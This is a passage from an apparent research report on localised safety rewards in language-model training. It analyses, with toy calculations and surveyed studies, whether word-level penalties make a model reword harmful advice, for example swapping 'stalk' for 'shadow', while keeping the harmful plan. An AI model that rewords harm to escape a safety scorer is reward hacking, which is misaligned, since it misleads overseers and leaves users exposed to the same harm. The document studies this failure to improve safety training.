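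It would fail in another way, though. "If" isn't harmful, and an equally safe response would be penalised wherever its wording differed from what the rewriter expected. The credit would still depend on wording, though not on conspicuous wording in particular. In practice such penalties may partly average out, since a good rewriter's choices vary with the context, whereas a slur is treated the same way everywhere.

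Zhou and colleagues also ran the cleanest comparison of local and whole-response rewards in this literature. They trained one model on the token rewards and another on the sum of those rewards, given once per response. Both used the same scorer, so only the localisation differs. GPT-4 compared each model's safety with that of the starting model, and a separate reward model scored usefulness, where less negative is better.

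| Training | Safety win rate, 2B model | Usefulness, 2B model | Safety win rate, 7B model | Usefulness, 7B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.50 | −3.45 | 0.50 | −2.65 |
| Ordinary reward model, one score | 0.59 | −9.57 | 0.60 | −12.23 |
| Rewriter, summed into one score | 0.71 | −9.16 | 0.64 | −8.22 |
| Rewriter, token by token | 0.88 | −4.14 | 0.81 | −4.03 |

The 2B and 7B models have two and seven billion parameters. Localising the reward improved safety and preserved most of the usefulness that the single score destroyed. With the ordinary reward model, the policy had drifted into answering with refusals. The reported spread is wide, up to 0.24 on the win rates, and the adverse effects of local rewards might not show up in these two measures. Still, GPT-4, acting as a neutral judge, found the token-by-token model safer than its counterpart, which is the opposite of what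 one would expect if localisation inevitably moved credit from harm to surface words.

### Who judged the results

An evaluation can distinguish less harm from fewer flagged words only if its judge doesn't share the reward's bias towards those words. The experiments differ considerably in how well their judges meet this condition.

| Work | Source of the local reward | Judge of the result |
|---|---|---|
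| Wu and colleagues | Perspective | Perspective |
| Li and colleagues, TOLE | A toxicity classifier of their own | Perspective and human raters |
| Cao and colleagues, RELC | Spans marked by GPT-3.5 or Llama 2 | Perspective, which also gave the whole-text reward |
| Li and colleagues, RED | Helpfulness and cost models | The same two models, GPT-4 and a small human panel |
| Belaire and colleagues | A language model judge and a guard model | The same definition of reward |
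| Zhou and colleagues | A rewriter trained on preferences | GPT-4 and a separate usefulness model |

The results of Wu and colleagues and of Belaire and colleagues, the headline figures for RELC and the costs reported for RED can't separate less harm from wording that scores better. TOLE's toxicity figures are slightly better evidence, because they come from Perspective, which wasn't the classifier that gave the reward, and because people also rated its outputs. Among the automatic comparisons, only those by GPT-4, for RED and for the rewriter, use a judge from a different family of tools than the reward. Both mostly favour local rewards, but GPT-4 may have surface biases of its own, such as towards caveats. The human panel for RED had 20 people, with ten questions each.

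These experiments also give the trained model's scores without reporting how the penalties changed when the penalised text was reworded, and a better judge wouldn't fill that gap. Cao and colleagues printed their critic's prompt in full, so anyone could run it, with a current model in place of GPT-3.5, on a few hundred pairs of harmful sentences that differ only in their most alarming word, and count how often changing that word removes the critic's mark.

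## What a penalty on a word changes in the model

A penalty on one word could still make a model safer if training removes the harmful advice along with the word. The second premise is that this mostly doesn't happen, because the penalised word loses much more probability than the plan around it. The third is that the lost probability goes to other harmful wordings before it goes to harmless answers. Both premises depend partly on the mathematics of training, which we can work through by hand in a small example. The starting probabilities are invented, so the results show what the training rules imply under simple assumptions and don't describe any real model.

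### Three possible answers

Suppose the user who wants his former partner back asks for advice, and the policy has only three possible answers. With probability 0.60 it tells him to stalk her, with probability 0.25 it gives the same advice but uses the word "shadow", and with probability 0.15 it tells him to accept her decision. So 85% of its answers are harmful. The reward is −1 for the answer containing "stalk" and 0 for the other two.

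Developers usually combine such a reward with a charge for moving away from the original model. The charge is a weight b times the KL divergence, which is the average of log(new probability ÷ old probability) over the new policy's answers. Training then tries to maximise

average reward − b × KL divergence

and the policy that does this best is

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(reward ÷ b)

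*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets the formula as Bayesian updating, with the original model as the prior and the exponential as the evidence. At b = 0.5, the factor for "stalk" is exp(−2), or about 0.135, which reduces 0.60 to 0.081. The other two answers stay at 0.25 and 0.15. Dividing all three by their sum gives new probabilities of about 0.17, 0.52 and 0.31.

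| Weight b | "Stalk" | "Shadow" | Harmless | All harmful answers | All harmful answers if both words draw the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60% | 25% | 15% | 85% | 85% |
| 1 | 36% | 40% | 24% | 76% | 68% |
| 0.5 | 17% | 52% | 31% | 69% | 43% |
| 0.2 | 1% | 62% | 37% | 63% | 4% |
| Towards 0 | 0% | 62.5% | 37.5% | 62.5% | 0% |

The second premise is true here. "Stalk" disappears, but the harmful share falls only from 85% to 62.5%. A stronger push can't lower it further, because the two remaining answers get the same reward. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) proves the general result for rewards with two values. As b approaches zero, the best policy becomes the original model restricted to outputs that avoid the penalty, with their relative odds unchanged. "Shadow" therefore remains five thirds as likely as the harmless answer, as it was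 before training.

The penalty on the word still reduced harm by about a quarter, and with other starting probabilities it would have reduced it much more. If the synonym had started at 0.05 and the harmless answer at 0.35, only 12.5% of the final answers would be harmful. The outcome depends on how the original model splits the probability not on the penalised word between harmful rewordings and harmless answers. A model that already tends to decline puts little probability on harmful rewordings, whereas one trained to do whatever users ask may put much more on them.

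The formula also makes precise the third premise, that rewording is the easier escape because it needs a smaller change. Measured by KL divergence, moving entirely to "shadow" is a change of 1.39 (the natural logarithm of 1 ÷ 0.25), and moving entirely to the harmless answer is a change of 1.90. A mixture of the two in their original proportions needs the smallest change, 0.92, which is why the best policy doesn't reword every time. "Easier" here only means more probable to begin with, so the harmless answer would have been the easier escape if it had been the likelier of the two.

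A real scorer would probably still penalise the synonym a little. In the earlier substitution test, the penalty fell from 0.8 to 0.1 when "shadow" replaced "stalk". The remaining 0.1 changes the odds of the synonym against the harmless answer from 5:3 to 5:3 multiplied by exp(−0.1 ÷ b). The harmful share is then 38% at b = 0.1 and 18% at b = 0.05. A reward with a lexical share of 87.5% can therefore still remove most of the harm if b is small. But a helpfulness reward that gives 0.1 more to the advice the user wanted would cancel the remaining penalty and restore the odds of 5:3. The lexical share alone therefore doesn't predict the outcome, which also depends on how large the remaining penalty is compared with b and with any other reward the reworded answer receives.

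### The path to the optimum

These figures describe the best policy, but training may stop well before reaching it or never move toward it. Without the KL term, every policy that avoids the penalty scores the same, whether it always writes "shadow" or always gives the harmless answer. Dymetman calls this a degeneracy. The path training takes determines which of these policies results.

We can follow the path in the example. A language model computes each probability from a number called a logit, and the basic training rule changes each answer's logit in proportion to its probability times its advantage. The average reward at the start is −0.60. "Stalk" therefore has an advantage of −0.40 and the other two answers have +0.60 each, which gives these changes:

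- "stalk": 0.60 × (−0.40) = −0.24
- "shadow": 0.25 × 0.60 = +0.15
- harmless: 0.15 × 0.60 = +0.09

The synonym gains more than the harmless answer because the model samples it more often, and repeating the step widens the gap. The harmless answer rises from 15% to about 23%, then falls. By the time "stalk" is down to 1%, roughly 87% of the answers are "shadow" and 12% are harmless, so 88% are harmful, slightly more than before training.

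Two results from the literature on reasoning models fit this pattern. *Mid-Training with Self-Generated Data Improves Reinforcement Learning in Language Models* (2026) proves that when a few options hold nearly all the probability, most of the probability that a single update takes from a penalised token goes to the other likely options. *Beyond the Sampled Token* (2025) reports that penalising the most likely token can flatten the distribution, while penalising a less likely one can concentrate probability at the top. Both effects occur in the example. The harmless answer benefits while "stalk" is in the lead and for a while afterwards, but once "shadow" is well ahead, each further penalty on "stalk" mainly strengthens "shadow".

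A KL term should in principle correct this by pulling the policy back to odds of 5:3, but Dymetman doubts that it works this well in practice. Real networks can't represent every distribution, and he argues that a small b then drives the optimiser towards a few outputs that earn the full reward. In one of his toy comparisons, one policy is valid 98% of the time but puts 88% of its probability on a single output, while another is valid 93% of the time and nearly preserves the original odds. The first policy scores better once b is small enough. Dymetman studies the loss of variety in models trained on problems with checkable answers, so applying his work to safety is an inference. It suggests that training may settle on one way around a penalty, and nothing in the reward ensures that this way is harmless.

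### From the penalised word back to the plan

So far, choosing the word has also meant choosing the plan. In a longer response, the plan often comes first. A response that opens with "Find out when she finishes work" is committed to the harmful advice many tokens before the word "stalk" appears. Whether the penalty on "stalk" discourages the plan depends on how much of that penalty is assigned to the opening.

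PPO usually works this out with generalised advantage estimation, a method that Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015) developed for simulated robots in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*. It starts from the surprise at each token, meaning how much worse or better the prospects look after the token than before it:

d(t) = r(t) + γV(t+1) − V(t)

Here V is the value function, a learned prediction of the reward still to come, and γ is the discount factor. The advantage adds up the present surprise and all later ones, with a second factor λ that shrinks the later ones further:

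A(t) = d(t) + γλ d(t+1) + (γλ)² d(t+2) + …

If an untrained value function predicts zero everywhere, the surprises equal the rewards, and the weight of a penalty shrinks with each token back. When γλ is 0.95, 36% of the penalty arrives 20 tokens back and 8% arrives 50 tokens back. At 0.99, the figures are 82% and about 60%. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes 0.95 as a common starting value for λ. Early in training, therefore, a plan that begins a paragraph before the alarming word receives very little of the penalty.

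A good value function moves the blame towards the point where the penalty becomes predictable. As Schulman and colleagues explain, it allows an action to be judged before the delayed reward arrives. The example can be split into two steps: the policy first opens with either the plan (85%) or the harmless answer (15%), and later, within the plan, writes either "stalk" (71%) or "shadow" (29%). The overall probabilities are the same as before. An accurate value function predicts −0.60 at the start and −0.71 once the response has committed to the plan, because "stalk" now follows in 71% of cases. Opening with the plan therefore receives credit of −0.11, however many tokens separate it from the word. If the response then writes "stalk", that word receives only the remaining −0.29. A harmless opening receives +0.60.

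This is the best theoretical argument against the second premise, because it means a penalty on a word can discourage the plan that usually leads to it. But the effect weakens as the model learns to reword, because the gap between the two openings is the probability that "stalk" follows the plan. Once the model writes "stalk" in only 10% of its harmful responses, the gap falls from 0.71 to 0.10, and training does little to discourage the plan.

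This argument does not apply to TOLE's update, which uses only each token's own reward, so no later penalty reaches the opening. Unless the opening itself changes the classifier's rating, the plan stays at 85% and only the word changes. *Stepwise Credit Assignment for GRPO on Flow-Matching Models* (2026) identifies the same limitation in models that refine an output in steps instead of writing text, where each step's gain captures only the immediate improvement. The paper proposes adding later gains, with a discount factor of 0.95 per step, so that early decisions get credit for what they make possible.

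The next table compares the four cases when "stalk" has fallen to 1% of all answers. The gradient rows leave out the KL term and let the model adjust each choice independently.

| Training | "Stalk" | "Shadow" | Harmless | All harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best policy with a KL term, b = 0.2 | 1% | 62% | 37% | 63% |
| Basic gradient, one choice among three answers | 1% | 87% | 12% | 88% |
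| Basic gradient, plan first and word later | 1% | 41% | 58% | 42% |
| Immediate reward only, plan first and word later | 1% | 84% | 15% | 85% |

The reward and the starting probabilities are identical in all four rows, yet the harmful share ranges from 42% to 88%. When the model makes one choice, "shadow" competes directly with the harmless answer and starts with a higher probability. When the plan comes first, "shadow" can only take probability from "stalk", and the harmless opening has the better average result at every stage. The second premise therefore doesn't hold for policy gradients in general. It is most likely to hold when the alarming word comes at the point of decision, or when the algorithm assigns credit mainly to tokens near the reward, and least likely when the plan reliably predicts the word and the value function has learned this.

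That last condition is hard to meet. Schulman and colleagues show that setting λ below 1 biases the result only if the value function is inaccurate, whereas discounting with γ biases it even if the value function is perfect. In practice, value functions are always somewhat inaccurate. Wu and colleagues trained GPT-2 large but used the smaller GPT-2 base for its value function because memory was limited. Such a network may well learn to predict an insult a few tokens ahead, but predicting a penalty from the first line of a plan is much harder.

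### Why splitting a score adds no bias of its own

When local rewards telescope, their placement is mostly not what makes credit lexical. Write P(j) for the Perspective rating of the first j sentences, and P(0) for the rating of the empty text. The sentence rewards of Wu and colleagues telescope, so they add up to P(0) − P(n) for a response of n sentences. The whole-response reward was 1 − P(n). The two totals differ by P(0) − 1, which is the same for every response, so both rank all responses in the same order. The KL formula also gives the same optimum for both, because a constant added to every reward cancels when the probabilities are rescaled to sum to 1. If the best policy under the sentence rewards writes "shadow" in place of "stalk", the best policy under the whole-response reward does too, and the error comes from Perspective's ratings.

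Moving the reward to individual sentences also leaves credit unchanged if the value function is perfect and there is no discounting. From sentence j onwards, the sentence rewards add up to P(j−1) − P(n), which differs from the whole-response reward only by P(j−1) − 1. The text before sentence j fixes that amount, so the value function predicts and subtracts it, leaving the advantages identical. Local rewards help assign credit while the value function is still inaccurate, but they will assign it badly if the classifier's score jumps at single words.

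This is a case of a theorem from robotics and game playing. Ng, Harada and Russell asked in 1999, in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, which extra rewards a designer can add to help a learner without changing what it should finally learn. Their answer is to choose any function Φ of the state, called a potential, and pay the learner for the change in it:

extra reward = γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state)

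Adding these extra rewards does not change which policies are optimal. Other extra rewards could change them, unless one assumes more about the task. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) later characterised all the changes to a reward that preserve the optimal policies.

Klassen (2016), in lecture slides on the theorem, describes how a reward without a potential goes wrong. Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but didn't penalise it for riding away. The cyclist rode in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius, collecting the reward on every lap. With a potential, the penalty for riding away equals the reward for riding towards the goal, so a full circle gives no net reward.

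Every token makes a text longer, so it never returns to an earlier state. This simplifies the theorem, because we can take the running total of any series of local rewards as the potential Φ, and then only the condition on the end of the response can fail. Without discounting, Φ must be zero once the response is complete, so the extra rewards must add up to the same amount for every complete response to a given prompt. Replacing the whole-response score with the sentence rewards meets this condition, because it always changes the total by P(0) − 1.

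The separate span penalties used by Cao and colleagues can change which response gets the highest reward, even when the whole-text scorer stays the same, because the number of marked tokens varies between responses. Suppose that each marked token subtracts 0.5 from the reward. A harmless news report has a whole-text score of 0.8, but the critic marks a one-token word in it, so its total is 0.3. A piece of reworded harmful advice has a whole-text score of only 0.6, but the critic marks nothing, so its total is also 0.6. The combined reward therefore ranks the harmful advice above the report, reversing the order given by the whole-text score.

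Lacking the guarantee is sometimes useful, because the theorem preserves whatever the original reward ranks highest, including its mistakes. If the span critic can recognise a polite plan for harassment and the whole-text scorer can't, a developer should want the span penalties to change which response is best. The theorem implies only that the separate penalties add new preferences, which need their own substitution test.

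The guarantee also fails in Li and colleagues' TOLE, but for a different reason. The sigmoid gives even a neutral word a reward of 0.5, so the rewards for a longer text would add up to more. The squashing itself does little damage, since a single fall of 0.8 in the probability that the text is non-toxic lowers the sum by 0.19, and eight falls of 0.1 lower it by 0.20. The much larger problem is that the update never sums the rewards, so later rewards can't correct earlier ones.

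Discounting causes a milder form of the same problem even under PPO. Suppose one sentence repeats a threat and raises the rating by 0.5, and the next, 20 tokens later, makes clear that the speaker condemns it and lowers the rating by 0.5. Without discounting, the return at the first sentence is zero. With a discount of 0.95 per token, it is −0.5 + 0.36 × 0.5, or −0.32, so the first sentence keeps nearly two thirds of a penalty that the context should have cancelled. This happens when the reward is a plain difference of ratings. The potential formula avoids it by multiplying the next state's potential by γ. A low λ has a similar effect when the value function fails to predict the correction. Discounting, rather than localisation, can therefore make the credit from a telescoping reward more lexical than its scorer.

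If both rewards have the same optimum, as in the derivation, the lower toxicity that Wu and colleagues found under sentence rewards must come from faster learning or different settings. After a search, they used a KL weight of 0.1 and a λ of 0.95 for sentence rewards, and 0.3 and 0.99 for the whole-response reward. They chose these values so that both models would write about equally fluent text, and they report that a higher KL weight goes with higher toxicity. In the three-answer example, the best policy still writes "stalk" 5% of the time at b = 0.3 and almost never at b = 0.1. Part of the measured advantage may therefore come from the weaker KL term that the sentence rewards allowed, rather than from better placement of the penalty.

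### Penalties that spread through shared parameters

The main objection to the calculation is that it lets the model adjust each choice separately. A real network uses the same parameters for every word and context, so an update against "stalk" also changes the probability of "shadow", of the plan, and of sentences about herons stalking fish. If a network stores the two verbs in nearly the same way, penalising one could penalise both, and the table's last column, where both words are penalised, would be the better guide.

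There is a standard formula for this spread. In the version given in *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), training on output y in context x changes the log-probabilities in another context x′ by approximately

−η × A(x′) × K(x′, x) × G(x, y)

Here η is the learning rate, and G is the direction in which the training example pushes the logits. K, the neural tangent kernel, measures how far the logits in the two contexts depend on the same parameters in the same way. A converts changes in logits into changes in log-probability. An update in one context has almost no effect on the other if K is close to zero, and a large effect if K is large. The paper uses the formula to study why safety training makes models refuse harmless prompts, and applies it only to the first token of the response because whole sequences are much more complicated.

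The simplest version of the network's last layer shows how similar two words have to be. The network computes a vector for the context, and a token's logit is the dot product of that vector with a vector belonging to the token. Assume that all token vectors have length 1, that the vector for the harmless opening is unrelated to the other two, and that training adjusts only the context vector. Let c be the similarity of "stalk" and "shadow", from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. The first update then changes the logits in these proportions:

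| | Change in logit | If c = 0 | If c = 0.5 | If c = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Stalk" | −0.24 + 0.15c | −0.24 | −0.165 | −0.12 |
| "Shadow" | 0.15 − 0.24c | +0.15 | +0.03 | −0.042 |
| Harmless | 0.09 | +0.09 | +0.09 | +0.09 |

Once c exceeds 0.25, the harmless answer becomes more likely relative to the synonym, and once it exceeds 0.625, the synonym's logit itself falls. The objection therefore requires only moderate similarity between the two words, which is enough to reverse the synonym's early lead. But the harmless opening may well resemble "stalk" too, since both are instructions to the same user, and this would weaken the effect. The outcome depends on whether the network places "shadow" closer to "stalk" than to the harmless alternative in that context.

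Nobody seems to have measured how far a safety penalty on a word carries over to its synonyms, but there is evidence that penalties spread. *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* (2025) reports that penalising certain tokens in wrong answers significantly lowers the probability of correct answers. Its remedy is to score tokens for this side effect in advance and reduce the penalty on the worst ones. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) describes a related effect of penalties, in which the probabilities of the good and the bad response both fall during training. These findings only partly support the objection, because in both cases the penalty spread to text that the developers wanted to keep.

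The kernel measures how similar two texts are to the network, which may differ from how similar they are in harm. "Stalk her after work" has the same purpose as "shadow her after work", but it also shares a verb with "the heron stalks its prey". A penalty on the first sentence that carries over strongly to the second may also carry over to the third. The model would then become safer but also more likely to avoid harmless uses of "stalk".

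Training data affect whether similar wording or similar plans matter more. If the penalised examples contain dozens of different alarming words in many kinds of harmful plan, the updates against individual words point in different directions and partly cancel, while the updates against what the plans have in common add up. The penalty should then transfer strongly to the plan. If the penalties repeatedly fall on the same few words in varied contexts, the examples share the words instead, and transfer to the plan should be weak. Developers could estimate this transfer before training, because the kernel can be computed from the untrained policy. *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025) cites earlier evidence that the relative influence of one example on another stays roughly stable during fine-tuning.

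Rewarding the model's rewording also counteracts transfer. Each time the model samples "shadow" and escapes the penalty, that answer has a positive advantage, so the update directly raises its probability. Shared parameters can delay this, perhaps long enough for the harmless answer to become more likely and stay that way. But if the model keeps sampling reworded answers and the scorer keeps failing to penalise them, nothing in the reward discourages them.

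## Whether penalised models stop the harm or reword it

To find out whether a penalised model rewords its harmful answers, a researcher would need to train it with a localised safety penalty, count how often the flagged words appear before and after, and judge the harm in the content without relying on the scorer that set the penalty. If the model were rewording, the count would fall steeply but the harm would change little. Two searches of preprints from 2025 and 2026 found no experiment with all three parts, though one may exist elsewhere or under other terms. The nearest evidence comes from an experiment with penalties on training text, two older studies in which people read what detoxified models wrote, and research that trains systems to reword on purpose.

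### Penalties on tokens in the training text

Coalson, Bae and colleagues (2025), in *IF-GUIDE*, penalise individual tokens, but in the text a model learns from and not in the text it writes. Their tool is the influence function, an estimate of how much likelier some output would become if one training example counted slightly more. The method has three steps:

1. For every token in a corpus of a billion, estimate how far it pushes the model towards a set of toxic completions, and subtract how far it pushes the model towards harmless ones. The subtraction discounts punctuation and words like "the", which influence everything.
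2. Pick tokens with scores in the top 1%, starting with the documents where they cluster, and add their immediate neighbours, until the selection reaches 2% of the corpus.
3. Train as usual on the remaining tokens, but reverse the sign for the selected ones, so that training makes them less likely in their context.

Adding the neighbours substantially improved the results, which suggests that the penalty works better when it covers more than the most conspicuous token.

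The trained models then continued up to 10,000 web prompts, 25 times each and for at most 20 tokens. The researchers counted the prompts that drew at least one toxic continuation. Detoxify, an open classifier trained mostly on explicit toxicity, supplied one count, but it had also picked the toxic completions for step 1, so it isn't an independent judge. The second count came from ToxiGen-RoBERTa, a classifier for implicit toxicity such as stereotypes, which played no part in the training. These are the counts for a model with a billion parameters:

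| Method | Prompts flagged by Detoxify | Fall | Prompts flagged by ToxiGen-RoBERTa | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.1% | | 56.3% | |
| Remove documents with listed words | 44.8% | 24% | 45.5% | 19% |
| Remove documents Detoxify rates as toxic | 35.7% | 40% | 41.0% | 27% |
| DPO (training on preferred and rejected completions) | 43.3% | 27% | 40.6% | 28% |
| RAD (a reward model reweights each next token) | 13.8% | 77% | 27.8% | 51% |
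| Token penalties | 6.5% | 89% | 23.0% | 59% |

If the penalised model had kept its insults and only changed their wording, the second classifier, ToxiGen-RoBERTa, should still have flagged about 56% of the prompts. It flagged 23%, so the model did not simply reword all its insults, though it may have reworded some. Both classifiers rated the same continuations, so for at least 16.5% of the prompts (23.0 minus 6.5), ToxiGen-RoBERTa flagged a continuation and Detoxify flagged none. DPO lowered both counts by about the same proportion, while the two methods that act on single tokens lowered the explicit count much further than the implicit one. Rewording toxic content in milder language would produce this pattern, but so would a classifier whose false alarms don't decrease as toxicity falls. Removing whole documents also produced a smaller gap in the same direction, so acting on tokens can't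 fully explain the pattern.

Coalson and colleagues tested only the next word. On 426 prompts where the ordinary model's next word would have been toxic, they tracked the probability of toxic words through the layers of the network. By the final layer, it was 0.16 in the ordinary model and 0.13 after DPO. After the token penalties, it never exceeded 0.004 in any layer. This does not establish their conclusion that the penalised model avoids toxic concepts entirely, because a model could give the explicit words no probability and still express the same contempt in other words. Another of their experiments also casts doubt on the conclusion. They computed the average difference between the model's internal activity on toxic and non-toxic prompts, then subtracted multiples of it while the penalised model was writing. The share of prompts with a toxic continuation rose to 100%. Unless the edit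 simply broke the model, the penalised model could still produce toxic continuations, and training had added something that suppressed them.

The experiment also leaves out the mechanism that should make rewording likely. The model writes nothing during training, so it can't be rewarded for escaping the penalty. The experiment does support the objection about shared parameters, which is that penalising a small fraction of tokens can also suppress toxicity that a classifier of explicit language detects poorly.

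### What human readers found

In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) had people read the output of detoxified models. The researchers started from a model with 1.4 billion parameters and tried three methods, alone and combined: removing training documents that Perspective rated as toxic, drawing up to four continuations and keeping the first that a separate classifier passed, and steering the model's internal state away from predicted toxicity. On toxic prompts, the strongest combinations reduced the probability of at least one toxic continuation among 25 from 87% to 8%.

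Those figures came from Perspective, so the researchers then collected human ratings of 300 continuations for each setting, with at least three annotators per text. The annotators judged whether a continuation added to the toxicity of its prompt. Their average ratings also fell, largely in step with Perspective's. If the models had learned to be toxic in words that Perspective scores as mild, Perspective's ratings would have fallen without a matching fall in the human ratings.

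This is encouraging, but it only partly tests the third premise. None of the three methods penalises particular words in a model's own writing. The study defines toxicity as rude, disrespectful or unreasonable language that is likely to drive people out of a discussion, so wording is a large part of what the annotators were judging. Reworded harm would have low Perspective scores, but the researchers oversampled continuations with high scores. They corrected the averages for this, but still had relatively few ratings in the low-scoring range where reworded harm would appear.

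After strong detoxification, human annotators judged most of the continuations that Perspective scored above 0.75 to be non-toxic. Of the texts from the model with the strictest training filter that scored above 0.5, 30.2% contained the word "gay".

As training makes toxic text rarer, a larger share of an unchanged classifier's alarms are false. Suppose a classifier flags 80% of toxic texts and 2% of harmless ones. If one text in ten is toxic, 18% of its alarms are false. If training reduces toxic texts to one in 200, 83% are false. Its penalties would then fall mostly on harmless text towards the end of a successful training run, and if identity terms trigger the false alarms, they would mostly teach the model to avoid those terms. For similar reasons, Welbl and colleagues doubt that lowering automatic scores further would reduce toxicity as people judge it.

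### Side effects on text by and about minorities

In the same study, Welbl and colleagues measured how well the filtered models could still predict harmless text. They used the loss, the average negative log-probability a model gives each token, so a higher loss means worse prediction. The unfiltered model predicted Wikipedia sentences about female and male actors almost equally well, with losses of 3.414 and 3.412. After filtering, it predicted the sentences about women less well than those about men. The unfiltered model also predicted text about Hispanic Americans better than text about European Americans (3.46 against 3.68), but filtering worsened predictions more for text about Hispanic Americans than for text about any other ethnic group tested. It also worsened predictions more for tweets in African-American English than for tweets in White-aligned English.

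These losses may understate the problem. Welbl and colleagues prove that filtering a model's outputs can't raise the loss per token by more than −ln(ε) ÷ n, where ε is the lowest share of texts the filter accepts and n is the text's length in tokens. If the filter always accepts at least a quarter of 100-token texts, the loss per token rises by at most 0.014, even if the filter blocks every text that mentions an actress. A model can therefore almost stop discussing a subject with little change in standard measures of fluency.

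*Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak and colleagues, 2021) found similar damage in GPT-2 with four detoxification methods. Steering the model with a toxicity classifier multiplied its perplexity by 2.1 on harmless tweets in White-aligned English and by 4.3 on harmless tweets that mention a minority identity. Crowdworkers compared the detoxified models' continuations of 100 half-finished tweets with those of the original GPT-2. They judged the detoxified continuations less toxic but worse written, and the decline in quality was greater after prompts in African-American English, where every detoxified model tended to change the subject.

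Xu and colleagues blame the labelled comments these methods learn from. Annotators unfamiliar with the dialect mistake it for abuse, and much real abuse names a minority, so both the dialect and the names become correlated with the toxic label. The resulting models moved away from the subject, whereas a simple account of rewording would predict that they find a new name for the group. So suppressing a word can also suppress what surrounds it, which here was harmless conversation. Most of these methods use a classifier to steer the model as it writes, so the result is better evidence about the classifiers than about how a penalty spreads inside a network.

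*Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) found the bias in reward models too. It compared paired texts in African American Language and White Mainstream English, in effect a substitution test that changes the dialect instead of swapping in a synonym. The reward models were on average 4% less accurate at predicting human preferences on the African American Language texts, and often scored the White Mainstream English versions higher. They also steered conversations towards White Mainstream English when the prompt was in African American Language.

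A better scorer can reduce such effects, at least on automatic measures. In *Reward Modeling for Mitigating Toxicity in Transformer-based Language Models*, Faal, Schmitt and Yu (2022) trained GPT-2 with a whole-response reward from a classifier designed to associate social identities less strongly with toxicity. They report that its output was less toxic than that of earlier methods, including on prompts that name social groups.

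Some evidence on dialect looks more like rewording. *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024) reports that training on human feedback made models describe African Americans more favourably when a prompt named them, but had no clear effect on the models' prejudice towards speakers of African American English when the prompt didn't mention race. The paper describes this as teaching models to mask racism. The results of *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026), which had models rate the writers of paired tweets on 12 traits, are more mixed. The bias wasn't consistently stronger when the dialect went unnamed, and it remained pronounced when the prompt named it. Neither paper tests a penalty on particular words, so they show at most that ordinary preference training can improve what a model writes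 about a named group without changing a related judgement.

### Rewording on purpose

Researchers on text detoxification treat rewording as the goal, building systems that turn a rude comment into a polite one with the same meaning. If a customer calls a waiter an idiot and adds that the soup was cold, a good system drops the insult and keeps the complaint. The same operation, applied to advice on stalking a former partner, would replace "stalk" with "shadow" and keep the advice.

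*XDetox* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2024) rewords toxic text token by token. It calculates how much each token contributes to a classifier's toxicity rating, masks those that contribute most, and fills the gaps with words that are likely under a model of non-toxic text but unlikely under a model of toxic text. It then keeps the candidate sentence with the lowest toxicity. On one set of online comments, the average Perspective rating fell from 0.738 to 0.189. Crowdworkers also judged the results less toxic and more fluent than those of three older systems, but nobody asked them whether the hostile message had survived.

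Replacing tokens can also change the message, and Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the original meaning is sometimes lost. In the paper's main example, "An ugly life for an ugly man" becomes "An amazing life for an ordinary man", which is kinder because the meaning has changed. A model that avoided a penalty by replacing words clumsily might therefore become safer by accident, since a plan with the wrong words may no longer work.

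Ke, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *To Paraphrase or Not*, ask which comments a system should paraphrase at all. They first have a language model sort out three kinds of comment that it should filter instead:

- comments so malicious that no harmless version could keep the meaning
- comments that would have no point left once the toxicity was gone
- spam and gibberish

They count hate speech and threats among the cases that no paraphrase can make harmless. For the remaining comments, the system first identifies the harmful intent, then rewrites the comment and checks the result with a classifier.

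Their worked example is a comment that girls are obsessed with Ivy League degrees. The first paraphrase says that women "tend to overvalue" such credentials. This is rewording in this report's sense, because it contains no rude word but keeps the stereotype, and the system rejects it. The second paraphrase drops the harmful claim by attributing the attitude to "some individuals", and it passes. Telling the two apart required a checker that could recognise a politely phrased stereotype.

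The full system, built on the language model Llama, dealt correctly with 77.4% of comments from the Chinese platform Xiaohongshu, compared with 47.8% for the same model simply told to detoxify them. Most of the gain came from recognising when not to paraphrase, which alone raised the figure to 69.4%. The share of suitable comments that the model paraphrased successfully rose by only 1.5 points.

Ke and colleagues also tested MaRCo, the older system whose gap-filling method XDetox uses, on a set of English comments and counted only 5.4% of its paraphrases as successful. On comments from the same source, Lee and colleagues had found that MaRCo lowered the average Perspective rating from 0.738 to 0.294. The two tests used different samples and standards, so the figures aren't directly comparable. Still, a method can more than halve a toxicity rating and fail nearly every time by a stricter criterion.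 Ke and colleagues attribute the failures to poor fluency and to toxicity that runs through the whole comment, which simple replacement can't remove.

Much of this research defines its task in a way that excludes the difficult cases. *GemDetox at TextDetox CLEF 2025* (2025) explains that a 2025 competition in 15 languages counted only offensive words in sentences that also had neutral content worth saving, and left out sarcasm and coded hate speech. *ylmmcl at Multilingual Text Detoxification 2025* (2025) gives an example outside those limits, in which a system had to rewrite a message demanding that someone describe the size of her breasts. The system replaced the slang word with the standard one and left the demand unchanged.

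Reinforcement learning can teach a model to reword harmful text while keeping its meaning. *Text Detoxification* (2025) trains a system with rewards for both lower toxicity and preserved meaning. It reports success on both, but describes the system's handling of implicit toxicity as weak. A safety reward combined with a reward for giving users what they ask for has a similar structure, although no developer would intend it to teach paraphrasing.

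The same ambiguity affects attempts to clean up training data. *Detoxification for LLM* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) rewrites a collection of hateful statements to remove toxic tokens while keeping the meaning as close as possible to the original, then trains models on the result. For GPT-2 XL, the probability of a toxic continuation fell from 42% to 18%. These figures come from Detoxify, which was also used to help choose among the rewrites, so the drop doesn't show whether the model's output became less harmful or only more politely worded.

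### When fewer bad words mean less harm

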